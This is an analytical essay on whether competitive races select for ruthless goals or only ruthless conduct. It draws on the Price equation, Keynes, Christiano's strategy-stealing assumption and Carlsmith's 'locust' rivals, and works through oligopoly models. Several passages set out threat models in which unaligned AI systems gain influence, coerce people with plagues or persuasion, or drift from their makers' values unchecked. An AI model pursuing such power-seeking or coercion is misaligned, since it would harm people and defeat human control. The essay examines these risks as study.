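# Does racing select for ruthless behaviour or for ruthless goals?

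## What competition can select: behaviour, final goals, or both

When most of a prize goes to whoever gets there first, competition tends to reward speed, secrecy and cutting corners on safety. Firms compete in this way for markets, states for weapons, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) for the most capable systems. Since at least the 1990s, writers on the long-term future have asked whether such races affect goals as well as behaviour. The winners may want different things from the agents who entered, leaving no one who would use the winnings well. The opposing view is that ruthlessness is only a means, and that a person, a company or a machine can race as hard as its most ruthless rival, win, and then stop being ruthless.

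The disagreement depends on what an agent wants and why. A terminal goal, or final goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants only because it helps to reach something else, as most people want a driving licence. A racing strategy is conduct that helps to win a competition, whatever the racer's reason for wanting to win. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists things that people enjoy for their own sake, including humour, love, art, friendship and parenting, and calls agents who keep such interests "eudaemonic". Humane goals here are roughly these interests plus concern for the welfare of others. Ruthless goals leave all of these out, or replace them with power and growth.

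Suppose two laboratories, Alder and Birch, are racing to build the same powerful technology. Both keep their results secret, make their staff work through weekends, and have cut a six-month safety review to six weeks. Alder's director wants the technology to cure diseases and benefit people everywhere, while Birch's director wants to rule. Each must win to achieve their goal, so they make the same decisions during the race, and an inspector who spent a year in each laboratory could not tell their goals apart. The difference appears once one of them has won and starts using the technology.

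In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith compared a utilitarian with an agent that wants only to make paperclips. The two fight or bargain in the same way until the end, when they use what they have gathered differently. The strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that agents with good goals can always copy a rival's way of gaining influence without any added disadvantage. Carlsmith thinks it may well be false.

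Alder's director has a race-then-stop plan, which is to compete as hard as rivals until secure and then return to humane conduct. The plan depends heavily on what "secure" means. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else.

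### Three questions about the plan

Three questions need separate answers: whether racers with humane goals lose more often than others, whether racing changes the goals of those who stay in, and whether a winner would stop acting ruthlessly once secure.

Competition can change the mix of goals among racers through filtering or reshaping. Filtering happens when humane racers lose more often, which shifts the mix even though no individual racer's goals change. Reshaping changes the goals of racers that stay in the race, so it can shift the mix without anyone losing. Assadi draws a similar distinction in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, where he describes how competition might lead to a future almost no one would have chosen. It might change which type of actor dominates or what the actors prefer, or it might have large side effects that make the world worse while everyone's goals stay the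 same. The distinction between filtering and reshaping matters for the race-then-stop plan. Assadi points out that if competition has already changed what the actors value, a later chance to end it comes too late, because the people who then choose the future will do so with the changed values.

A winner would stop only if it were both able and willing to. In *The Future of Human Evolution* Bostrom argues that only a singleton could safely stop for good. A country that favours humane activities at the expense of output will fall behind countries that do not, so the selection it has ended at home resumes between countries. On this argument, winning a market or a war is not enough. Assadi suggests that binding agreements among several powers might also be enough, or a technology that makes defence so much easier than attack that a community can ignore its neighbours. None of these conditions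 would make a winner want to stop. Bostrom says singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and one controlled by Birch's director would be secure enough to stop but would have no reason to.

### Filtering and reshaping in one equation

The Price equation, which George Price derived for evolutionary biology, separates the two routes exactly:

Δv̄ = Cov(w, v)/w̄ + E(wΔv)/w̄

Let v be 1 if a racer's terminal goals are humane and 0 if they are ruthless. A bar over a letter means the average over all racers, so v̄ is the humane share of the field and Δv̄ is the change in that share over one round of competition. A racer's growth factor, w, is the number of racers (or amount of money or computing power) at the end of the round for each one at the start. Cov(w, v) is the covariance of growth and goals. It is negative when humane racers grow less on average than the others, and zero when the two groups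 grow equally. Δv is the change in one racer's goals during the round, and E is the average over the racers who began the round.

At the end of a round, each racer counts w times and has goals v + Δv, so the new average is E(w(v + Δv))/w̄. Subtracting the old average, v̄, gives Cov(w, v)/w̄ + E(wΔv)/w̄, because E(wv) − w̄v̄ is by definition the covariance of w and v. The first term is filtering. The second is reshaping, weighted by growth because a racer whose goals change counts for more if it goes on to prosper than if it fails.

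None of those steps depends on genes. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* applies the Price equation to learning and culture, and *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* applies it to the rules of online communities.

In a field where half the racers are humane, both terms are zero if all the racers follow the same strategy, grow at the same rate and keep their goals. The humane share then stays at 50% however brutally they behave, as in the case of Alder and Birch.

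Humane goals may slow a racer's growth. Humane racers might refuse to lie to investors, for example, or pay for checks that others skip. If they grow at 0.9 times the rate of the rest, average growth is 0.95 and the covariance is −0.025, so their share falls by 2.6 percentage points in the first round, to 47%. The share keeps falling even though no racer changes its goals, reaching 26% after ten rounds and 11% after twenty.

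If humane and ruthless racers again grow at the same rate, but 3% of the humane racers turn ruthless in each round, the filtering term is zero. The humane share is 27% after twenty rounds, although no racer has lost. With both filtering and conversion, it is about 5%.

| Humane share of the field, starting from 50% | After 1 round | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same growth, fixed goals | 50% | 50% | 50% |
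| Filtering only (humane growth 0.9 times the rest) | 47% | 26% | 11% |
| Reshaping only (3% of humane racers change per round) | 48.5% | 37% | 27% |
| Both | 46% | 18% | 5% |

These figures are shares, and a group's share can fall while the group grows. If the ruthless racers double in every round and the humane ones multiply by 1.8, the filtering row is the same, but there are far more humane racers at the end than at the beginning. Bostrom distinguishes between being outcompeted to extinction and being reduced to a dwindling fraction. He regards the second as a disaster too, because the resources that go to the others could have been put to better use.

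Filtering also needs variety among the racers. If they are all humane, the covariance is zero and filtering cannot begin. Reshaping can still make some of them ruthless, and filtering then favours those converts. Well-meaning founders are therefore some protection against filtering but very little against reshaping. Bostrom doubts that anyone could prevent such converts from appearing, because ordinary growth, learning and new ideas can all produce them, and he notes that an equal flow in the opposite direction would have to balance them. Carlsmith mentions that the two processes might reinforce each other, since an agent that comes to value power for its own sake may gain an edge by doing so, in which case the converts grow faster than the other racers.

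The rates of 0.9 and 3% in the table are invented, and the equation gives no reason to expect either in a real race. *Price's equation made clear* describes the equation as a mathematical identity, which holds whatever happens, and not a prediction. Keeping the 0.9 constant is also a strong assumption. Millidge (2025), in *when does competition lead to recognisable values*, a keynote that doubts whether competition strips values away, points to plankton, which compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean yet remain enormously diverse. When one type becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. If something similar held for ruthless racers, they would stop spreading before they had replaced all the others.

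The reshaping term covers every change that does not come from unequal growth. Biologists call this transmission bias, as *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* does, and the study of online communities also includes random change in it. The term includes the change when a founder retires in favour of a more ruthless successor, and also when a founder mellows with age. Attributing the change to racing therefore requires comparing the racers with similar people or organisations that did not race.

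The split between filtering and reshaping is partly a matter of choice. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* gives a version that takes the covariance with the goals racers have at the end of the round. In the first round of the "both" row, the share falls by 4.05 points. The version above assigns 2.63 of them to filtering and 1.42 to reshaping, while the alternative assigns 2.55 and 1.50. The difference is small at these rates and would grow if racers converted faster.

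### Inferring goals from conduct

The arithmetic assumed that v was known, but no one observes v directly. During a race, outsiders mostly see racing strategy, and if every racer has adopted it, the observed behaviour is the same in all four rows of the table. The equation still holds if behaviour replaces goals, but it then describes only how behaviour changed.

The spread of farming illustrates how much such an account leaves open. Farming communities could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, and over thousands of years they took most of it. According to Assadi, the hunter-gatherers migrated, died or took up farming themselves. Nearly everyone ended up a farmer, but that could have resulted from any mixture of the three. It also doesn't show that those who took up farming came to want a farmer's life. Early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than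 foragers, and Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen the change if they had had a choice.

Bostrom describes two further cases in which agents' behaviour is a misleading guide to their goals. Some humane agents might survive a long struggle only by permanently suppressing their humane inclinations. Their goals would be unchanged, but from outside they would look exactly like agents whose goals had changed. Others might foresee that humane activities will make them lose their position, and cut back before any rival has overtaken them. Behaviour would then shift across the whole field before competition had begun to filter out agents or reshape their goals.

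Even a perfect census of goals could not show whether competition had filtered racers or reshaped their goals if it counted only totals. Reshaping at about 7.4% per round, with no filtering, lowers the humane share to 11% after twenty rounds, just as filtering does. After ten rounds the share is 23% with reshaping and 26% with filtering, a difference too small to detect in noisy data. Telling the two apart requires following the same racers over time and recording which ones dropped out and which ones changed.

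Competition can filter goals only if humane goals alter conduct in ways that put their holder at a disadvantage, or if others can see the goals and react to them (how far others can see them is called observability). If goals made no difference to conduct and no rival, investor or recruit could detect them, growth could not depend on them except by chance. Where goals do alter conduct, a close enough observer might also detect them from the small things that Alder refuses to do and Birch does not.

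Some kinds of available evidence reveal more than others about racers' final goals. Records of conduct can show who cut safety work, who grew and who dropped out. If they cover the same racers for long enough, they can also show whether a racing strategy spread by imitation or by elimination, but they do not show what the imitators wanted.

Stated values, from interviews, questionnaires or company charters, are closer evidence of final goals. Researchers can also ask the same people about their values before and after they compete, which helps to distinguish those who were already ruthless from those who became ruthless. However, both of the directors above would say they want to cure diseases, because saying so attracts staff and money. Anonymity removes some of that incentive, but it doesn't help when people are mistaken about their own goals.

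Conduct after the pressure ends is the best evidence of an agent's goals, because racing strategy no longer brings an advantage. A commenter on Millidge's talk argues that agents who cooperate because it is useful will turn on their allies as soon as it stops being useful, whereas real friends will not, and that the two are hard to distinguish until then. The same test applies to ruthlessness. If Alder restores its six-month safety review once it is secure, that is fair evidence that its director's goals survived. If it does not, there has been carry-over, meaning that conduct learned under competition has persisted in a setting without it.

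Ruthless conduct that carries over after a race still doesn't prove that the racer's terminal goal has changed. The same commenter distinguishes things that people value in themselves from habits that once served a purpose, and says people drop habits quite easily when circumstances change, though it may take them a while to notice that they should. Habit could therefore explain a week of ruthless conduct after the race, but ten years of it would be harder to explain that way. The observer also needs to know what the racer was like beforehand, to avoid mistaking an agent who was ruthless from the start for one whom the race changed. Finally, conduct after the race is informative only if the racer believes the pressure has ended. A laboratory that has beaten every present rival but expects a new one next year is still racing, so its conduct reveals no more about its goals than it did before.

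## The argument that humane agents can race and then stop

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes proposed a race-then-stop plan for whole societies. He expected living standards in the leading countries to rise to between four and eight times their current level within a century. If the world also avoided major wars and rapid population growth, these countries would by then have solved "the economic problem", the struggle to get enough to live on. People could then admit that loving money for its own sake is "a somewhat disgusting morbidity" and drop the customs that reward it. Until then, Keynes wrote, "avarice and usury and precaution must be our gods for a little longer still", because greed accumulates capital.

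Keynes's race is against scarcity, which, unlike many rivals, can be overcome permanently. People can fully satisfy absolute needs, such as food and shelter. But Keynes recognised that they also have relative needs, which they feel only when satisfying them lifts them above their neighbours, and he conceded that these may be insatiable. A race for relative position has no natural end, however rich the racers become.

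He also doubted that people would find stopping easy. They had been "trained too long to strive and not to enjoy", and he thought most of the rich people of his day, who were already free from want, had failed at leisure. He borrowed an example from the children's novel *Sylvie and Bruno*, in which a professor owes a tailor two thousand pounds and offers to double it if the tailor will wait another year. The tailor agrees, as he has for years, and the professor expects him to keep agreeing until he dies. The tailor's final goals need not have changed, because waiting one more year makes sense every year. A laboratory that could make its lead a little safer by racing for one more year has the same problem.

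Keynes's forecast about leisure has done badly so far. Pecchi and Piga, in *Revisiting Keynes*, summarise it as a working week of no more than fifteen hours by 2030, and a normal full-time job in a rich country still takes more than twice that. According to *Financial History* (2018), the economist Paul Samuelson agreed with Keynes but noted sadly that the affluence of the 1990s had not weakened economic ambition in America. This counts against Keynes's timetable, but it doesn't show whether people kept striving out of habit, for relative position, or because they had come to value striving itself.

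Keynes thought that some people, the "strenuous purposeful money-makers", might race and carry the rest into abundance, and that the people who had kept up the art of living would be the ones to enjoy it. Some writers on AI imagine a similar division of labour. Carlsmith distinguishes the labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what those values are about. AI systems might likewise compete while people keep their humane values and decide how to spend the proceeds.

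### Copying a rival's strategy

For the plan to work, humane agents must keep up while the race lasts. The best-known argument that they can is in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019). He imagines that unaligned AI systems, whose goals are foreign to people, control 1% of the world's resources and that people control the other 99%. He asks whether people could then expect to end up with 99% of the universe.

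Suppose the people split into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources, and every group copies whatever the unaligned AI does to gain influence. A hundred parties of equal size are then following the same strategy, so each can expect 1% of the final total, and the 99 groups together can expect 99%.

Christiano takes this reasoning from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which contains a proof. In Taylor's game, each player chooses an action, and the rules divide a prize among the players based on those actions. The shares always add up to 1 (hence "unit-sum"), and the rules are the same for every player. Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, and knows the probabilities with which its opponents choose their actions. It can form k − 1 groups as large as the opposition and have each group draw its actions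 from those same probabilities. By symmetry, the opposition and each of these groups expect the same share, s. These k shares add up to at most 1, so s is at most 1/k, which leaves the coalition an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k. In Christiano's case, k = 100.

The theorem guarantees a large majority only roughly its proportional share, and according to a reply to Taylor, a coalition of almost two thirds cannot get more than half in some games. It guarantees minorities nothing useful. In another of Taylor's games, only players who choose the same action as the majority share the prize, so a majority coalition can collect nearly everything by picking one of many actions at random and having all its members take it. Christiano accepts this asymmetry. If ruthless agents prefer to work with each other, humane agents can do the same, but they gain as much only if they are at least as common.

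Copying is also harder outside the game. A plan to buy the mine next door is useful only to someone who lives next to a mine, and Taylor says it is not obvious how to translate one agent's plan into another's circumstances. Christiano thinks money and most other resources make this fairly easy, because an AI working for people can do exactly what an unaligned AI does and pay the proceeds into a different account. He requires the influence gained this way to be "flexible", meaning that people can decide later what to do with it; otherwise they could win the race and still be unable to stop.

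If the assumption holds and humane racers act on it, racers of the same size expect the same growth whatever their terminal goals, so the filtering term in the Price equation is zero on average. Luck can still favour one side in a particular race, and humane racers who could copy their rivals but refuse to will lose ground. The assumption is only about how much influence a racer gains, so it doesn't rule out reshaping. For example, Alder's director could match everything Birch does for twenty years and come to enjoy it.

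Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and concludes that it "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth to serve as a starting point. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, suggested in the comments that the assumption was better understood as a research goal, and Christiano agreed that this goal deserved its own name. Christiano worries most about a technical failure, in which people can build powerful AI but can't make it do what they want. Building it would then be a good strategy only for whoever shares the AI's goals.

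### Handicaps that come with humane goals

Carlsmith supposes that people have solved this technical problem, and asks whether good values would still put their holders at a disadvantage. His hardest case is a rival with "locust-like" values that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Unlike even the paperclip-maker, which wants resources to make something, a locust might burn a whole galaxy without regret to reach the next one 1% sooner.

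In a small model, two civilisations each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each can burn any part of what it owns, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to how much each burns. If both value what they keep as much as what they win, each does best by burning a quarter of a galaxy. Each keeps a quarter and wins a half, for a total of 0.75 galaxies. If they had agreed to burn nothing and split the second galaxy equally, each would have had one full galaxy.

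If a locust replaces one of the two humane civilisations, it burns its entire half. The remaining humane civilisation's best reply is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy, which leaves it with 0.59 in all, while the locust wins 0.71. The humane civilisation's share of the resources falls from 50% to 45%. It could keep its 50% share by burning everything as well, but that would destroy some of what it was racing for and leave it with only 0.5 of a galaxy.

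An agreement would help the first pair because both dislike the waste. Carlsmith calls such cases negative-sum dynamics, and he is optimistic that better technology for making credible commitments will let agents avoid many of them. An agreement would not solve the problem of the locust, because it likes burning resources and building weapons and would be giving up what it wants.

Carlsmith also lists less exotic handicaps. A humane agent may refuse to lie, cheat or steal. The most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, so that using it defeats the purpose of winning. Carlsmith is wary of taking comfort from the success of liberal democracies, because the evidence spans about a hundred years and covers few of the possible political systems. Agreement can help if the rival uses these methods only because they work. A firm that lies to win contracts also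 suffers from the lies of others, and might accept a ban enforced on everyone. A rival that is indifferent to suffering might switch to a kinder method if someone compensated it for what it lost by switching. Either bargain requires the humane side to give something up if the ruthless method was giving its rival an edge.

Humane agents are also vulnerable because they want to keep biological humans alive. Christiano notes that an AI with no such concern could threaten people with an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems they live on. That AI may be vulnerable too, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure. People can also be persuaded. If an AI serves whatever a certain person wants, a rival can redirect it by changing that person's mind, and some values may be easier to spread than others. People could protect themselves by cutting off nearly all contact with outsiders, but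 few would accept such a life. A rival might agree to give up plagues or propaganda, but it would want something in return for giving up an advantage that only it had.

Reflection takes time, and Carlsmith thinks an agent that skips it may gain ground even while making mistakes by its own standards. It might adopt a strategy that involves great suffering and would have appalled it on reflection. A pause that bound everyone would serve what both sides would want on reflection, but the hasty side has to reflect a little to see this. The last handicap is the need to prevent value drift, an unintended change in what an agent or its successors want. An agent that does not care about drift avoids this handicap, and gains nothing from an agreement that requires everyone to prevent it.

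Humane agents also spend resources on living well. In Christiano's example, the unaligned AI has 1% of the resources and devotes all of them to its influence over the long-run future, while people devote a tenth of theirs. The AI might then end up with about 10% of that influence. He regards this as a one-time loss that doesn't affect the rest of the argument, and suggests that a majority could recover some of it, for example by taxing savings. Wei Dai replies that even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the universe's potential value.

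These handicaps all depend on the rival, and Carlsmith admits that he gets to choose it. A bad agent can have scruples or dependants of its own, and the locust is a special case, constructed to want whatever others would agree to avoid. Actual competition may never produce one, but Carlsmith also thinks that valuing power for its own sake gives an agent an edge, which might gradually make competitors more like locusts.

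### Caution as a weakness in bargaining

A humane racer can lose to a rival less strange than a locust. Suppose two laboratories, Alder and Birch, are racing. Alder can rush its launch, with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of a disaster that ruins both laboratories. If Alder waits, Birch gets the same choice, and if both wait, each has an even chance of winning. Alder can also concede. Its director values an Alder victory at 3, a Birch victory at 2 and ruin at 0. Birch's director values a Birch victory at 3 and everything else at 0.

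Birch would rush, because rushing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to its director and waiting is worth 1.5. If Alder waits, it therefore faces a 60% chance of a Birch victory and a 40% chance of ruin, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to its director. Rushing is worth 1.8 and conceding is worth 2, so Alder concedes. Alder loses the race because of its humane goals, since it would rush and win 60% of the time if its director valued a Birch victory as little as Birch's director values an Alder one.

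Taylor's theorem doesn't apply here because both sides can lose, so the shares need not add up to 1. Better negotiation wouldn't help Alder either, because nobody takes the risk and no alternative suits both sides better, even though Birch gets the whole prize. Christiano describes the same weakness on a larger scale, where a group with 1% of the power threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The other 99% can't make the same threat because they would never want to carry it out. Christiano is unsure how much this matters but can imagine it mattering a great deal.

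The result depends on how bad the rival is. Alder concedes only because its director values a Birch victory at more than 1.8, which is 60% of the value the director places on an Alder victory. If Birch's rule would be nearly as bad as ruin, even a humane director would rush. Caution therefore puts a director at the greatest disadvantage against rivals who are somewhat worse, and such rivals are probably more common than would-be tyrants.

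### If defence is easier than attack

Humane civilisations could survive most of these handicaps if holding territory were much easier than taking it. They would expand more slowly but would keep their territory without matching their neighbours' weapons. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, and concludes that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Both figures are guesses. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident about defence in space, and that their confidence surprises him.

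Even a perfect defence protects only what a civilisation already holds. If most of the universe is unclaimed, locusts could take a larger part of it without attacking anyone. How much larger depends on the physics of space travel. If a small fraction of a galaxy's energy is enough to send probes out at close to the speed of light, burning the rest would add almost nothing to their speed, although it might allow locusts to send more of them.

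Comments on the talk raise two further problems for a defensive strategy. A race to launch probes early would put those who wanted to think first about what to do with the universe at a disadvantage. The second problem is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. If agents could trigger it, even one with few resources could ruin the future for everyone. Strong borders would not prevent this, so someone would have to police every region.

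### Who checks the successors?

One argument over whether competition will keep shaping values depends on how much agents must give up to prevent value drift. It starts from the observation that hard-working agents gain resources faster than pleasure-seeking ones, so competition should favour a taste for work. The usual reply, the race-then-stop plan, is that patient agents can work just as hard now and enjoy the proceeds later, so competition puts no pressure on their values.

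The reply is that a patient agent has to make sure that its future self, and whoever acts for it later, will want what it wants now, which takes effort. An agent that is glad for any successor of its own to have power, whatever the successor wants, can skip this work. It can try new designs, copy itself freely and send the copies far away. People already face small versions of this choice. Some give to charity while young because they fear losing the desire to, and some religious believers avoid ideas that might weaken their faith. Countries have founded colonies that later broke away and became powerful, which extended the parent country's influence without preserving its control.

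Suppose careful agents multiply by 1.8 in each generation because they spend time on checks, and all their successors share their values. Careless agents double, but 15% of the successors of those that still hold the original values end up with different ones. Agents whose values have changed also double. Starting from one agent of each kind, there are about 357 careful agents after ten generations. The careless line has 1,024 members, of whom about 202 still have their founder's values. The careful founder has passed its values to more agents than the careless founder has, but its descendants make up only 26% of the population, and about 60% of the population hold values that neither founder chose.

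The rates are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. An agent that wants its values to last does better to check for drift whenever drift would harm it more than checking would, as in this example. Competition therefore favours some checking but not perfect fidelity, and every check slows an agent that needs perfect fidelity in order to stop later. The pressure to skip checks is probably strongest where fresh resources are plentiful and the technology is new, because speed then brings the largest gains and designs are hardest to check.

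Defenders of the patient strategy reply that machines could make checking easy. A machine's goal might be a separate component that stays fixed while the rest of the system improves. Machines also don't have to die, and they might be able to inspect each other's minds. But present AI systems don't have such a cleanly separated goal, and keeping a component labelled "goal" unchanged would not guarantee that the system kept pursuing the same thing. Machines may also redesign themselves far more radically than people can, which gives them more to check.

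Christiano calls drift between generations the most obvious way strategy-stealing has failed in the past. A sixteenth-century nobleman with precise wishes for the distant future had almost no way to secure them. Christiano worries about this much less than about AI, partly because he is inclined to let later generations follow their own values, as earlier ones did for his. He also thinks there is a good chance that machines will make most decisions within sixty years, after which handing over to a new generation would be optional. That last reason holds only if checking the machines is practical.

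### Whether a singleton escapes

A singleton has no outside rival, so it no longer loses any share of the field by running checks. It can spend a century designing a successor. This lack of rivals is the strongest reason to think that a winner could stop safely, and it also removes the external filtering that Bostrom fears.

Competition would continue inside the singleton. Departments compete for budgets, officials for promotion and ideas for followers, and each contest can favour goals that the singleton as a whole does not share. A singleton that suppressed all these contests might stagnate until it failed. Carlsmith adds that preventing competition would take great foresight about internal conflicts and unexpected changes, and that selection operates at so many levels that it is hard to say what shutting it down would mean. If the singleton spread to other stars, its most distant colonies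 would also be hard to govern.

The measures could be ugly. Carlsmith's examples include bans on creating agents with locust-like values, and limits on reproduction, settlement, technology and military power. He compares them to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him. A government strong enough to enforce such rules could become totalitarian, or grow complacent, like a monopoly. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least against locusts.

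A questioner at the talk asked what would happen if a civilisation that had tamed itself met aliens that had not. Carlsmith answered that the tamed civilisation would lose or get caught in an arms race, though he guesses that life is so rare that there may be nobody to meet. A singleton more worried about aliens might keep racing against a rival that never appears.

### What unchecked competition would leave

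How much a winner should risk to end competition depends on how bad the alternative is. Bostrom describes two futures in which life becomes ever more complex and capable while everything people value disappears. Both could begin with uploads, which are human minds running on computers. In one, uploads save effort by hiring specialised modules to do their arithmetic, talking and eventually decision-making. Those who prefer to think for themselves lose to more efficient competitors, and the economy may end up with sophisticated machinery but nobody capable of enjoying it. In the other future, the workers remain conscious but do only repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

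Bostrom thinks present comforts are a poor guide to whether this could happen. People enjoy art, games and friendship because such tastes helped their ancestors, and nothing guarantees that they will keep helping. Incomes have also been able to grow for two centuries because people have far fewer children than they could support. Uploads could copy themselves in days. Without limits on copying, their numbers would grow faster than any economy, and average income would fall until they could barely afford to run, leaving no room for the humane activities people now enjoy.

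One hope is that art, humour and play would survive as displays. A peacock's tail signals health because only a healthy bird can grow one, and writing poetry may advertise a good mind in the same way. Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploads would not need. An auditor could verify an upload's abilities with fewer resources than it would take to show them through poetry. And some displays are merely wasteful, such as the ceremonies in which chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, destroyed their own wealth in public. He says there is no strong reason to think that conditions will favour art, humour and play, or that they won't.

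Carlsmith thinks that even a world of locusts might keep some of what people value, because some of those things are useful. Locusts have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would need intelligence and would keep learning. There might also be plenty of consciousness, if it comes with any mind that models itself and the world, but nobody knows whether it does. The world might also stay varied, as new strategies keep displacing old ones. He is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty, and notes that missiles are well designed for their purpose but not very beautiful.

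Cooperation is useful too, but mainly with partners who can reciprocate. Agents could therefore trade and keep their promises while caring nothing for anyone too weak to help them in return, and Carlsmith doubts that kindness to the weak would last. He compares the best version of such a world to nature today, which has both good and bad. He thinks the worst version is likely enough that people should not simply let competition run its course.

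## Formal models of when selection reaches goals

In early models of evolution in games, each player had a fixed strategy, and more successful strategies spread. In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered a method in which goals spread instead. Güth later named it the indirect evolutionary approach. Each player has a goal and chooses whatever action serves it best. The players' actions together determine each player's material success, measured in money or offspring, for example. Goals that bring their holders more success become more common. Economists have used the method to study altruism, spite, vengefulness and the desire for status.

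A player who wants something other than success can do better than one who aims at success directly, because rivals who can see what it wants may change their behaviour in response. The player may gain more from that change than it loses by aiming at something else.

### Two firms and a taste for output

Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. If they produce q₁ and q₂, the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂, so firm 1's profit is q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂). Each firm chooses its output without knowing the other's choice, and profit determines which goals spread.

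If firm 1 wants only profit, its best output is (1 − q₂)/2, because its profit is zero at outputs of 0 and 1 − q₂ and peaks halfway between them. Firm 2's best output is likewise (1 − q₁)/2. Both conditions hold only when each firm produces 1/3. The price is then 1/3, and each firm earns 1/9, or about 0.111.

Now let firm 1 maximise its profit plus αq₁, so that it values each unit of output at α for its own sake. It behaves as if the price were higher by α, and its best output rises to (1 + α − q₂)/2. If firm 2 knows this and still wants only profit, solving the two conditions together gives

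q₁ = (1 + 2α)/3 and q₂ = (1 − α)/3.

The price is (1 − α)/3, so firm 1's profit is (1 + 2α)(1 − α)/9, which is highest at α = 1/4. Firm 1 then produces 1/2, firm 2 produces 1/4, the price is 1/4, and firm 1 earns 0.125. This is more than firm 1 would earn if it wanted only profit, because firm 2 expects it to produce more and cuts its own output.

If firm 2 can't see firm 1's taste for output, it assumes that it faces an ordinary profit-seeker and produces 1/3 instead of cutting back. Firm 1 produces (1.25 − 1/3)/2, or about 0.458, which pushes the price down to 0.208. Firm 1 earns about 0.095, less than it would have earned by wanting only profit.

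If both firms' goals are visible and can evolve, firm 1 produces (1 + 2α₁ − α₂)/3 and the price is (1 − α₁ − α₂)/3. Firm 1's profit is the product of the two, which is highest when α₁ = (1 − α₂)/4. The corresponding condition holds for firm 2, so both settle at α = 1/5. Each produces 0.4 at a price of 0.2 and earns 0.08. *Strategic commitment to pursue a goal other than profit* (Rtischev, 2012) derives this result for firms with any constant unit costs. Both firms would earn more if neither valued output, but a firm that went back to wanting only profit would earn 0.071 if its rival still valued output.

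| Goals | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both want only profit | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Firm 1 values output at 1/4, and firm 2 sees it | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Firm 1 values output at 1/4, and firm 2 does not see it | 0.458 | 0.333 | 0.095 | 0.069 |
| Both value output at 1/5, and both see it | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

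Selection therefore acts directly on a visible goal, because rivals react to the goal itself, while a hidden goal affects success only through its holder's actions. If firm 1 hid its taste for output and produced 1/3 until the competition ended, it would earn 0.111 like every other firm, as the race-then-stop plan requires.

A hidden taste for output is an advantage in a contest that the richer of two firms wins. Firm 1 earns less than it could have, but still more than firm 2, which earns 0.069. In a large population of firms that meet in random pairs, the taste dies out, because firms with it earn 0.095 while most firms earn 0.111. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) assumes an infinite population partly to exclude the advantage seen in the two-firm contest, since earlier work had shown that spiteful behaviour can evolve in finite populations. Races between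 a few states or laboratories are much closer to the two-firm case.

It is also hard for a firm to hide its goals from a rival it faces repeatedly. Once firm 2 has seen firm 1 produce 0.458, its best reply is about 0.271, and firm 1 then earns 0.124. But a patient firm that wanted only profit could also produce 0.458. It would give up 0.016 in the first round and gain 0.013 in each later one, putting it ahead after two more rounds. This is strategy-stealing of the kind Christiano describes, and it removes the advantage of really wanting output, as long as the rival responds to past conduct and the race lasts long enough.

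### Which goals a visible commitment favours

A firm that values output is bad for its rival, but its motive need not be ruthless. It might make a medicine and want more people to have it. Rtischev describes the economist Alan Blinder's work on firms that care about their employees' welfare as well as profit. Such a firm behaves much like one that maximises revenue, and Blinder argued that this gave the typical Japanese firm an advantage over the typical American one. The advantage comes from being committed to high output, and a firm can have that commitment for humane or greedy reasons.

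Visible restraint can also raise a firm's profit if its rivals respond with restraint of their own. Suppose the two firms set prices instead of quantities, and each one's sales are 1, minus its own price, plus half its rival's price. If both want only profit, both charge 0.667 and earn 0.444. If firm 1 visibly dislikes output a little (α = −0.09), it charges 0.715. Firm 2 then raises its price to 0.679, and firm 1 earns 0.446. But firm 2 earns 0.461, so restraint would still lose a contest decided by who earns more.

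An owner can also make the commitment through a manager. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, show that owners who want only profit may do best to reward their managers for something else. Other economists have studied owners who choose managers for their personality, such as a compulsion to outdo competitors. These owners keep their original goal and hire someone with a more competitive one. This might let an owner race and then stop by replacing the manager afterwards, but the commitment works only if rivals believe that the owner won't replace the manager during the race.

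A goal other than profit can still be profitable, but only if it doesn't depart too far from profit. In Rtischev's model, each firm chooses to maximise either profit or revenue, and maximising revenue means ignoring costs. By his formulas, if both firms have the same unit cost and it is below a quarter of the highest price anyone would pay, both choose revenue and earn less than they would if both chose profit. If the unit cost is above a third of that price, ignoring it is too expensive, and both choose profit.

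### When rivals see some goals and miss others

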